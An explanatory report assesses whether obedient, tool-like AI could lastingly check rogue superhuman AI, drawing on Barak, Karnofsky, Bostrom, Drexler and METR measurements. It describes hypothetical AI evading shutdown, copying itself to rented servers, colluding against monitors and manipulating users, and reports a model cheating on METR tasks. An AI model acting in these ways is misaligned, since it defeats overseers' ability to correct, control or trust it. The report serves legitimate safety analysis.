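# Can obedient, tool-like AI be a lasting safeguard against autonomous superhuman AI?

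## What obedient, tool-like AI means

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Much of the worry in the field is about a future system that is far more capable than any person and acts on its own, against the interests of the people who built it. One proposed protection is to make sure that most AI systems instead do what responsible people ask, report truthfully on their work and leave the large decisions to those people. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), expects obedient systems to use most of the computing power that runs AI, and thinks humanity could then tolerate some bad ones. Without clear definitions of "tool", "obedient" and "safe", which are easily confused, it is hard to discuss whether such a protection could last.

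| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI | Follows the words and the intent of its instructions, and reports truthfully on what it does | A travel assistant looking for the cheapest flight skips one with a 19-hour stopover, which the traveller plainly would not want, and lists the fare it skipped |
| Tool-like AI | Does bounded tasks that people set, and pursues no long-term aims of its own | A map app proposes a route and leaves the driving to the driver |
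| Autonomous AI | Chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal over long periods without human approval | A program runs an online shop for months: it orders stock, sets prices and answers customers |
| Rogue AI | An autonomous AI that acts against the interests of the people responsible for it and outside their control | The shop program goes on spending the owner's money from a rented server after the owner has tried to shut it down |
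| Human-level AI | Does nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people | A remote colleague who could take over the accounts, the contracts or the code |
| Superhuman AI, or superintelligence | Does nearly all cognitive work much better than the best people | What a chess program already is to a grandmaster, but in law, engineering and persuasion too |

An AI system can be autonomous without having a will of its own. Yoshua Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that a system working towards a goal that people set has to form subgoals, and that autonomy can grow out of those. For example, a system asked to make a profit for a shop might start a price war or find a new supplier, though the owner asked for neither.

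### Obedience and tool-likeness

A system is obedient if it does what the people directing it want, and tool-like if it decides little for itself. A map app is both, which may be why people treat the two properties as one.

Suppose a freight company has an AI system run its whole delivery network for a year, with instructions to keep costs down, obey the law and stop when told. The system is obedient if it follows the company's intent, reports truthfully what it did and stops when told, but it is not tool-like, because it makes thousands of choices a day that no person reviews.

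The more familiar case is an AI that is tool-like but not obedient. A program that only summarises documents is about as bounded as a pocket calculator. If it invents quotations, it follows nobody's intent and its reports are false, but it is still a tool. A shopping assistant that quietly ranks washing machines by the retailer's commission is a less clear example, because obedience is always to someone, and this assistant obeys the shop but not the customer.

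Tool-likeness also has two parts. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group, Katja Grace separated goal-directedness, the extent to which an AI acts on a set of preferences, from oversight, the continuing say that people have in what it does. A system with less of one usually needs more of the other, because either its preferences or people must direct it. Her exception was the "autonomous tool", which works unsupervised but doesn't try to bring about any particular outcome. An example is a program that reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books. She thought such tools were plausible only for a limited range of tasks.

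There is also no sharp line between a tool and an agent, meaning a system that acts in the world to reach a goal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts even a question-answering language model as an agent once it interacts with a persistent world, because its answers are actions, though narrow ones. In practice, the software around a model determines whether a line of its text appears as a suggestion on a screen or runs as a command that moves money. Whether an AI is tool-like therefore depends on the whole system, and an engineer can change that in an afternoon without altering the model.

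Being a tool does not make an AI safe. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), sorts AI by autonomy, generality and capability, and sees the greatest danger in AI that combines all three. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable; the Go program AlphaGo was extremely capable but narrow. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw can take off a leg, but unlike the tiger, it does not act on its own.

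### Following orders and having good values

An obedient AI does good when the people instructing it want good things. An AI with good values of its own would pursue good ends whoever was in charge, so it would sometimes refuse instructions. Barak proposes obedience. Under his standard, AI systems must follow their principles, regulations and instructions in intent as well as wording, including in new situations, and people must be able to get a faithful account of the systems' reasoning and actions at any level of detail. The systems don't need "an inherent love for humanity", and they could carry out harmful instructions if somebody gave them. Barak regards intelligence and obedience as independent qualities, so in his view a system could work out fusion power and remain maximally obedient.

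Barak openly acknowledges that obedient AI would lack a safeguard that people provide when they act on their own judgment. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, helped reporters uncover the Watergate scandal, and Edward Snowden leaked details of the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes. Barak doubts that any government would willingly deploy AI that behaved like these men. As a partial remedy, he proposes ranking the rules so that AI in government follows the constitution and other laws before anyone's orders. Such a system would refuse an unlawful order because a text that people wrote and can amend required it to, not because it had reached its own view of right and wrong.

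If developers build values into a system and get them slightly wrong, the system has a reason to resist correction, because correction would interfere with its goals. People can tell an obedient system to stop. But this advantage is smaller than it looks, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A stop command helps with benign faults, but if completing the earlier command has become the system's final goal, the system will ignore the new one.

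### Karnofsky's proposal

The best-known argument for building AI tools instead of agents is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012. Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a small organisation that worked on "Friendly AI", meaning agents whose goals would be good enough to make them safe to release. He objected that the institute seemed to assume that any very capable AI would have to be an agent. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces the term "tool AI" to an exchange between Karnofsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn in 2011.

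Karnofsky's model for tool-like AI was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to bring about a high P in the world, so the program has no reason to trick its user. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in most or all modern software, and he expected the same of advanced AI.

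A badly worded request shows the benefit of a tool-like AI most clearly. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, gives the example of asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would list both and let a person choose.

Karnofsky answered several objections. Some critics said that a good planner must gather information, which is a kind of action. He replied that the tool could take its data as given and, where more would help, recommend what to collect and explain why. Others expected advanced AI to come from programs that rewrite themselves. He thought that process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. To the objection that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of rivals, he answered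 that the remedy was security against reckless builders, since anyone in that much of a hurry was unlikely to stop to apply a theory of friendly goals. This last answer is a large concession, because it makes the safety of tools depend on people not turning them into agents.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, responded the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He criticized the second step, which looks harmless. A chess computer's reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, and if a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check the claim. If the builders therefore reward plans that users understand and believe, the program selects explanations partly for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky repeated a commenter's example in which a program is asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It predicts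 certain death, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

He also disputed the claim that software naturally gives advice rather than acting on its own. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without human approval, which is often too slow or adds too little.

Yudkowsky's first objection has a partial answer. In *Superintelligence 16*, Grace observed that the risk of manipulation depends largely on what the program searches for. If it searches for the plan that would produce the most paperclips once carried out, making the plan persuasive doesn't help, because the program ranks a repellent plan that nobody would adopt above an attractive one that would produce fewer paperclips. If it searches for the *message* that would lead to the most paperclips, manipulation does help. A designer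 can choose the first kind of search, but the user may still miss a flaw in a plan that hides nothing, which is a serious problem when the plan is beyond human understanding.

### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom's book sorted advanced AI into four types. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow one. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, as an industrial robot does. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly towards very distant objectives; automated trading systems resemble this in a limited way. A tool is a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour".

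These types differ less in power than one might expect because, as Grace notes in her summary, each can more or less imitate the others. People can use a genie as an oracle by giving it only questions, and an oracle can write instructions for what a genie would have done. The main difference is in the precautions people can take. They can confine an oracle to a sealed computer with a text channel, which is hardly possible for a sovereign. But oracles and genies give enormous power to whoever operates them, while a sovereign could resist a corrupt operator. Bostrom therefore left open how the types rank on safety.

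Bostrom's doubt about tools starts from ordinary software, which often fails to do what its programmers intended. People survive these failures because the software is weak, so it is a poor model for something much stronger. A tool that could replace a superhuman agent would also need a powerful search for solutions, because nobody could program every task by hand. Bostrom warned that this search might return a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted, and a user who followed the plan would cause the same disaster as if the AI had acted. The program might also plan its own search, and find that the best plan begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt. He thought it might be better to build an agent on purpose, with its goals in a known place where people could inspect them.

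Even weak searches produce strange results. Bostrom describes an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that engineers considered indispensable. The winning circuit used the tracks on its own board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, which it then amplified.

This is a reason to distrust the label "tool", but it doesn't prove that every powerful tool becomes an agent. Grace questioned whether a powerful tool must be an open-ended search. A program that describes a plan's consequences selects its output for accuracy and need not select it for its effect on the world. Researchers still pursue such designs. Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a "Scientist AI" that its developers would explicitly train to be non-agentic. They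 warn that a system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) splits the work between a predictor and a surrounding program that runs searches and database queries under explicit, audited criteria. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described general intelligence as a collection of AI services instead of one agent.

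### What "stable" means

Obedient AI is a stable safeguard if it keeps working as AI improves and spreads, without needing new luck at each step. If each new generation of AI brings a 10 per cent chance that the safeguard fails for good, the chance that it still holds after ten generations is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so lasting that long would take luck. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with every generation, the safeguard is close to stable, though not perfect, because its chance of never failing stays above 80 per cent however many generations follow.

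Barak hopes that alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, will resemble cryptography, where a longer key cuts an attacker's chance of success exponentially, but he says nobody yet knows how the reliability of alignment will scale with the resources people put into it. The spread of AI technology is a separate problem, because a safeguard that relies on three careful companies is not stable if fifty can build the same systems two years later.

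This report starts with the strongest case for obedient AI. It then covers how many obedient systems there are, how capable they are, how much computing power they have, and whether defenders can stop the attacks that matter. After that, it covers whether the systems stay obedient as they grow stronger and whether people leave them as tools. It ends with whose orders the systems follow and how much time separates human-level from superhuman AI.

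## The argument that obedient AI would outweigh rogue AI

The case for obedient AI allows for some AI systems that are disobedient or that obey bad people. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak sets two conditions for living with them. AI obedient to responsible people must use the vast majority of inference compute, the computing power used to run AI systems rather than train them. People must also work to tilt the offence-defence balance, the cost of an attack compared with the cost of protecting against it, towards the defender.

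### The argument in steps

With the steps that Barak leaves unsaid filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence and obedience are independent, so engineers can make AI of any ability obedient.
2. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so most of the AI that companies sell is obedient.
3. Obedient AI therefore uses most inference compute, and so makes up most of the world's machine intelligence.
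4. Responsible people direct most of this obedient AI.
5. They use it to strengthen defences, early enough that stopping an attack does not cost far more than mounting one.
6. No rogue AI is so much more able, or so much better at planning, that numbers and preparation cannot make up the difference.
7. Rogue AI can therefore do damage, as criminals do, but cannot take over.

Barak asserts the first three steps and presents the next two as conditions. He never states the sixth, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because numbers don't always make up for ability. For example, a thousand chess beginners voting on every move would lose to a grandmaster.

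Barak says he will not defend the claim that AI of any ability can be obedient, but he gives a reason for hope. Training AI on tasks that people cannot supervise is currently very hard, and he believes developers must solve that problem to get superhuman AI at all. Following instructions in situations too complex to oversee is one such task, so developers who solve the problem can train obedience in the same way. If developers fail, AI stays weaker and less dangerous.

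A gap in this reasoning is that ability could improve faster than obedience wherever answers are easy to check. A computer can check a mathematical proof or test code without human judgement, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a system respected its user's intent. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm.

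The commercial step of the argument is easier to believe. Barak expects obedient AI to dominate for the first years or decades of human-level and superhuman AI, even if some people experiment with systems that have a sense of self or free will. Commercial demand supports this, since a firm would soon cancel software that paid only some of its invoices.

But customers can reward obedience only in the situations they see. Barak himself worries more about partial success than total failure. Developers might align AI well enough to sell it but discover too late that it causes harm in some situations. In a comment on *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that companies might even deploy systems they had already caught misbehaving.

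Customers also have no influence over AI that is never sold. A company could keep its best models for its own AI research, which Barak considers dangerous because each model would help train the next without the exposure that outside use brings. He hopes competition will prevent this, because if two companies have similar models and only one releases its model, that company gets the customers. A company with a long lead would face less pressure to release its models.

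How large a majority obedient AI needs depends on how much computing power defence takes compared with attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that rogue AI has 2 per cent of inference compute and uses all of it for attacks. Obedient AI has the other 98 per cent, but uses only a tenth of it for defence and the rest for work such as tax returns and software. The majority of 49 to 1 then shrinks to an advantage of about 5 to 1, so defenders can cope as long as stopping an attack takes less than about five times as much computing power as mounting it. In general, if rogue AI uses its whole share *r* to attack, defenders use a fraction *f* of the rest, and defence takes *k* times as much computing power as attack, the majority is large enough when *f*(1 − *r*) is greater than *kr*. People could divert more computing power to defence in an emergency if they noticed the attack in time.

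### Building the defenders first

Rogue AI is most dangerous when nothing comparable can oppose it. Drexler criticised scenarios in which a superhuman agent appears while all other AI is still weak. He expected a wide range of AI services to come first, because the research methods that could produce such an agent could produce those services earlier. Each service would do bounded tasks at a superhuman level, and one would develop new services. Somebody could still build a dangerous agent, and the services would make that easier, but people would already have superhuman advice and security when it arrived.

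Drexler argues that an AI's power depends on the capabilities of everyone else. Bostrom had listed the "superpowers" of a superhuman AI, including hacking, strategy and technology research. He defined a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation in that area. Drexler replied that an extremely capable AI might therefore have no superpowers if the rest of civilisation had good enough AI services.

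Drexler's plan begins with simulations in which some AI systems design attacks and others design defences, under rules that favour the attackers. People then use ample resources to install the defences that hold up. After that, they watch for threatening physical capabilities held by anyone they don't trust, and intervene when they find any. The plan doesn't require anyone to align the hostile agents. Drexler notes that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. But such a proof covers only the code, so an employee could still give away a password, and permanent surveillance would be hard to agree on. He acknowledges that his sketch raises more questions than it can explore.

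The blogger Scott Alexander, in a sympathetic *Book Review* (2019), imagined using anomaly detectors to find a rogue agent, planning systems to work out how to get rid of it, and military research systems to design the weapons. But planning a defense against a nuclear attack seems to take general common sense, because there are few past examples to learn from, and Alexander wasn't sure that developers could supply this without building agents. He also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, in which case they could come first.

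The second doubt now looks stronger. Drexler has since acknowledged that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them. Because the same model can run as a service or as an agent, any head start that services have over agents is likely to be short.

### Keeping the defenders from colluding

A majority of AI systems offers no protection if the systems cooperate against people. Many researchers have assumed that superhuman systems would cooperate this way, making it useless to have one check another. Drexler thinks designers can prevent this even if they trust none of the systems individually, by arranging the work so that collusion is a losing strategy for a selfish system. He restated the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it around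 1990.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many have to take part | Ask many systems for competing answers |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Add critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| The systems share a history and aims | They differ in both | Reward critics for finding faults in the proposals |
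| They can communicate freely | Information passes through few channels | Connect only the parts that need to exchange information |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone, mostly unobserved | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier cases |
| They all know that the conditions above hold | They know little about the wider situation | Give each system only what its task requires |

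Suppose a bank wants a plan to secure its payment network. Several systems from different developers propose plans, and others earn rewards only for finding faults. A system that hides a back door in its plan succeeds only if every critic misses it or keeps quiet. In the 2025 version, people then choose a plan with the help of competing AI advisers. Specialised agents carry it out in small steps, while separate systems monitor the budget and the results.

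Someone who expects AI systems to collude could reply that superhuman systems could coordinate to deceive people without communicating, because each could work out that the others exist and what they would do. Drexler answers that systems this capable would also work out that the others include rivals and judges quite unlike themselves, and that joint deception would therefore be risky.

His answer depends on the systems being different from one another, so it fits poorly with Barak's argument. Barak counts computing power, but protection against collusion depends on the number of independent actors. A million copies of one model might make up most of the world's machine intelligence, but they share a training history, so they probably share flaws too. To judge whether the defenders can check each other, researchers would need to count the independently trained models and test how often one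 catches a fault that another misses. If models from different developers kept missing the same planted back doors, the safeguard would be much weaker than the number of models suggests.

### Human-level help before superhuman danger

Drexler's method is meant for systems that people do not trust. In 2023 Karnofsky considered the more hopeful possibility that aligning roughly human-level AI might be easy, though he thought it might also be extremely hard. If it is easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones before anyone builds superhuman AI.

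He thought this plausible for several reasons. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they may already have a concept like "do what the supervisor is hoping for", and a little further training might be enough to make them act on it. A system with only human-level ability might be unable to fool its supervisors consistently, even if their audits were basic. Developers could also train AI "watchdogs" to make the best case that other systems are dangerous, while people check a random sample of those cases in depth.

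One of Karnofsky's reasons has weakened. He was reassured that reinforcement learning played only a small part in the best models of the time, because a system rewarded only for the outcome of a long task has more room to learn deception. He guessed that developers would train more on outcomes over time. Recent gains in coding and mathematics come from this kind of training, which rewards answers that a computer can check.

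Barak's version requires the obedient majority to guard against rogue AI indefinitely, whereas Karnofsky's requires this only until the majority finds a better safeguard. Large numbers of human-level systems could do alignment research and discover a method that keeps working above human level. They might also help demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose standards and monitoring, or find and fix security holes so quickly that defence overtakes attack. People and their aligned systems could then use their advantage to keep rogue AI rare.

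Karnofsky listed three main ways this could go wrong: AI might go from human level to far beyond it within months, human-level ability might come with ambitious aims, or attack might be so much easier than defence that a small minority could cause a catastrophe. He thought each was less than 50 per cent likely, but at least one could still be likely to happen. For example, if each had an independent 30 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Karnofsky claimed only that humanity had a better than 10 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew.

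The argument depends heavily on what happens when AI starts to do AI research. If this mainly produces more human-level systems, the obedient majority grows. If it instead makes each system more capable, people soon have to align systems unlike any they have dealt with before. Karnofsky thought the second outcome was more dangerous and more likely.

### A specialist against a generalist

Defensive AIs might not need to outnumber rogue ones if each is much better at its one job. The AI scientist Yann LeCun suggested this in a Facebook post, which Muehlhauser quotes in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). LeCun observed that a $30 toy can beat its owner at chess. Similarly, he wrote, if somebody built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow one whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that with equal computing power the narrow AI would win, because it could devote everything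 to the fight while its opponent also had to take over the world.

LeCun marked the post as not really serious, so Muehlhauser did not address the idea. It still deserves an answer, because specialised defenders are much of what Drexler proposes. Specialisation works best when the task stays the same. A chess program always has the same board and rules, but a defender on the internet faces an attacker that chooses the target, method and timing. A defender trained only on past attacks may not recognise a new one. The attacker can also copy itself to rented servers and avoid drawing attention, so that the specialist has nothing to destroy. LeCun's defender is more convincing as one of many, each covering a known kind of attack, with more general systems looking for unknown kinds.

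Muehlhauser did answer LeCun's claim that somebody would have to design a dangerous AI to be malevolent. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that a system often pushes a quantity to an extreme if its objective leaves that quantity out. For example, a system that runs a factory as cheaply as possible might let pollution soar because nobody included pollution in its goal. Rogue AI is therefore harder to keep rare, because careless builders are more common than malicious ones.

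### When the rogue AI is the better planner

Numbers and specialists may be of little use against an AI that plans years ahead better than any person can. Barak had already considered that case in 2022, when he and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people with weaker, obedient AI could still compete with such an AI, because the world is too unpredictable for very deep strategy to help much.

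The argument distinguishes AI with short-term goals from AI with long-term goals. A short-term goal results in a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a design for a bridge. Designing a bridge counts as short-term even though the bridge may stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A long-term goal, such as running a country for a generation, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. Short-term AI includes not only tools but also systems that drive cars and trade shares.

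Barak and Edelman accept that a powerful AI with long-term goals may one day exist. They deny that this is enough for people to lose control, because a rogue AI would have to outdo future people who have powerful AI with short-term goals, not just people as they are now. So the danger depends on the stronger hypothesis that, in several key fields, only AI with long-term goals will be powerful.

To test the hypothesis, they imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. In the first firm, an AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share, which the human executive can understand and later check. In the second, the AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation. Like a chess program's queen sacrifice, it makes sense only as part of an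 enormous tree of moves and replies, so the board of directors would have to trust it blindly.

Barak and Edelman think such strategies would bring little benefit outside games. In weather forecasting, for example, a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one over the next few days, but its lead shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead, until neither does better than the seasonal average. They expect the same in business and politics, which would make an AI engineer far more useful than an AI chief executive. Drexler reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that people usually have enough time to choose among them.

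The forecasting argument is sound within its limits, but an AI that cannot predict events a year ahead can still react faster than its rivals in the short term. It could revise its plans every minute and coordinate thousands of copies. It could also gather money, computers and access, which are useful in almost any future. A takeover might consist of many short steps, each more effective than the other side's response. One reader of the essay added that an AI needs to find only one strategy that people cannot match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy.

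Barak and Edelman mention another cautionary example, chess, in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, presumably because the humans would contribute nothing. Barak and Edelman can reply that chess has no hidden information or chance events, but the example still shows that a partnership can work well for years and then stop working as the machines improve.

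Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train long-term planners. In reinforcement learning, if each action has a chance *p* of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through *H* actions is (1 − *p*)^*H*. With a 1 per cent risk at each step, a system gets through 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would rarely receive a reward to learn from. They therefore expected developers to train powerful AI on short-term objectives, and saw no reason for long-term goals to appear unless they helped with those objectives. For example, a programming system might write the tests for its own future work. If it is rewarded for each task separately, it has no reason to write a faulty test that would lower its current score but make later tasks easier.

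At the time, they could say that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true for coding and mathematics, but both fields allow automatic checks, which they argue long-term strategy does not.

### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman draw their evidence about people from cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 6.7 on average, or about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors scored 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Members of parliament averaged 6.4 and mayors 6.2. The executives earned about three times as much as the doctors, 1.9 million kronor a year against 640,000. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent,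 around three standard deviations above the mean.

The data show that companies don't choose their leaders by test scores alone. But they compare occupations with different rules of entry. Medical schools select heavily on academic ability, while a chief executive may have founded or inherited the firm. The scores therefore cannot show how much better a given executive would perform with more ability. The figures allow a comparison within only one occupation, executives, whose average score rises with firm size, from 5.8 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 at firms with 25 to 249 and 6.7 at larger firms. This could mean that ability matters more as the job becomes more complex, though it could also reflect who gets hired.

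The larger problem is that everyone in the sample is human. The difference between 6.7 and 7.4 is about a third of a standard deviation, and nobody can extrapolate from it to a system that reads every contract in an industry overnight or runs 10,000 negotiations at once. Such a system might also have the other qualities that make executives successful, including experience, if it learned from the records of thousands of firms. The scores are evidence that cleverness alone doesn't put people in charge, but we can infer almost nothing from them about superhuman ability.

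### How long a task AI can finish

Measurements of AI itself are more relevant. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. A model with a five-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, however quickly the model itself works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models since 2019.

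*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from the same period, described agents that had built a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than the measured time horizons implied.

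METR has struggled to keep up with newer models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five take 16 hours or more. It also reports that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement.

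Equal multiples on this scale don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

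AI's progress from tasks of minutes to tasks of weeks does not by itself show that it will eventually be able to carry out a ten-year strategy. Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term tasks depends on whether people can judge the result when the work is done. A compiler, for example, passes or fails its tests however long it took to write. By that standard, most of METR's original tasks are short-term.

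AI does worse on the more open-ended tests, which are closer to what they had in mind. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models continued to improve exponentially in some areas. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

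Tests of individual models support the same conclusion. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

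These results support Barak and Edelman for now, because AI does best on work that people can check and less well when the job includes choosing the goal. They don't show that this weakness comes from the world being unpredictable. Designing a useful evaluation takes judgement, but it doesn't require forecasting the next decade. The gap may just reflect what developers have found easy to train, in which case it could close.

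The same weakness limits the defenders. Karnofsky's plan needs AI that can do original safety research, which includes designing evaluations. If obedient systems can write a compiler but not a useful test for a dangerous model, people have less help than they would expect from the amount of computing power alone.

Researchers could test the two-firm thought experiment by having a company run by a person with short-term AI compete against one run by AI alone, in simulated markets that last a month, a year and five years. If Barak and Edelman are right, any advantage the AI company has should shrink as the contest gets longer. If it grows, people cannot count on an unpredictable world to protect them from a better planner. Barak and Edelman could fairly reply that simulated markets are more orderly than real ones, so a win for the AI company would be weaker evidence than a loss.

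## Comparing numbers, computing power and ability

Barak's condition is that obedient AI uses the vast majority of inference compute. Whether the obedient side is ahead depends on how much computing power each side has, how much of it each side puts into the contest, and how much useful work each side gets out of it. Chip sales give a fair idea of the first. The other two are harder to measure, and differences in them can cancel a very large lead in the first.

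### Why a headcount misleads

The same data centre can run a few large AI models or many small ones, and its owner can change the mix quickly. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak suggests that it may be better to run the AI equivalent of 1,000 geniuses and ten countries of ordinary knowledge workers than that of one country of geniuses.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) avoids the problem by defining an AI "instance" as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model counts as several instances. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, study how populations grow, so their unit is an active system that can help add others. A controller and its helper programs count as one unit if they act together. A report of "10,000 rogue AIs" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the unit.

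Converting computing power into human workers doesn't settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* tried this for the hardware that ran OpenAI's models in 2025. Dividing the models' daily output of text by the speed of human thought gave about 80 million workers. Dividing it by the amount of text GPT-5 needs for a day's worth of METR's software tasks gave between 2.4 and 24 million. Dividing the hardware's speed by an estimate of the brain's gave 100,000. Epoch AI's overall estimate was about 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to 300 million. This estimate applies only to tasks the AI can do, because extra computing power doesn't help with the rest.

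Speed also matters. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of AI development, a leading company uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million superhuman systems at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they do as much thinking as 50 million systems would at human speed. The larger, slower group could search far more places at once, but the faster group would sooner finish a plan in which every step depends on the one before, because each system gets through a year of reasoning in about a week.

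The earlier condition for a large enough majority, *f*(1 − *r*) > *kr*, left all this out. If rogue AI gets *q* times as much useful work from each unit of computing power, the condition becomes *f*(1 − *r*) > *kqr*. Suppose the rogue share (*r*) is 1/1000, a tenth of the rest is spent on defence (*f*), and defence takes five times as much work as attack (*k*). The majority is then large enough only if *q* is below about 20.

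Researchers can estimate *q* by giving the best obedient system and the best system outside responsible control the same task and the same computing budget. The estimate will vary by task. If the obedient system fails a task no matter how large its computing budget is, no finite *q* describes the gap.

### How many copies the training computers could run

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, developers can run a great many copies. *Counting AGIs*, which uses AGI to mean roughly human-level AI, calculates the number of copies by dividing the available computing power by the amount one system needs. It includes the researcher Tom Davidson's calculation for GPT-4, an older model. The training computers could perform about 3 × 10^18 operations a second, and producing a token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long,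 took about 10^12 operations. The computers could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimated how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run. He assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train and need 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used for training would be enough to run the system for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each. This is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

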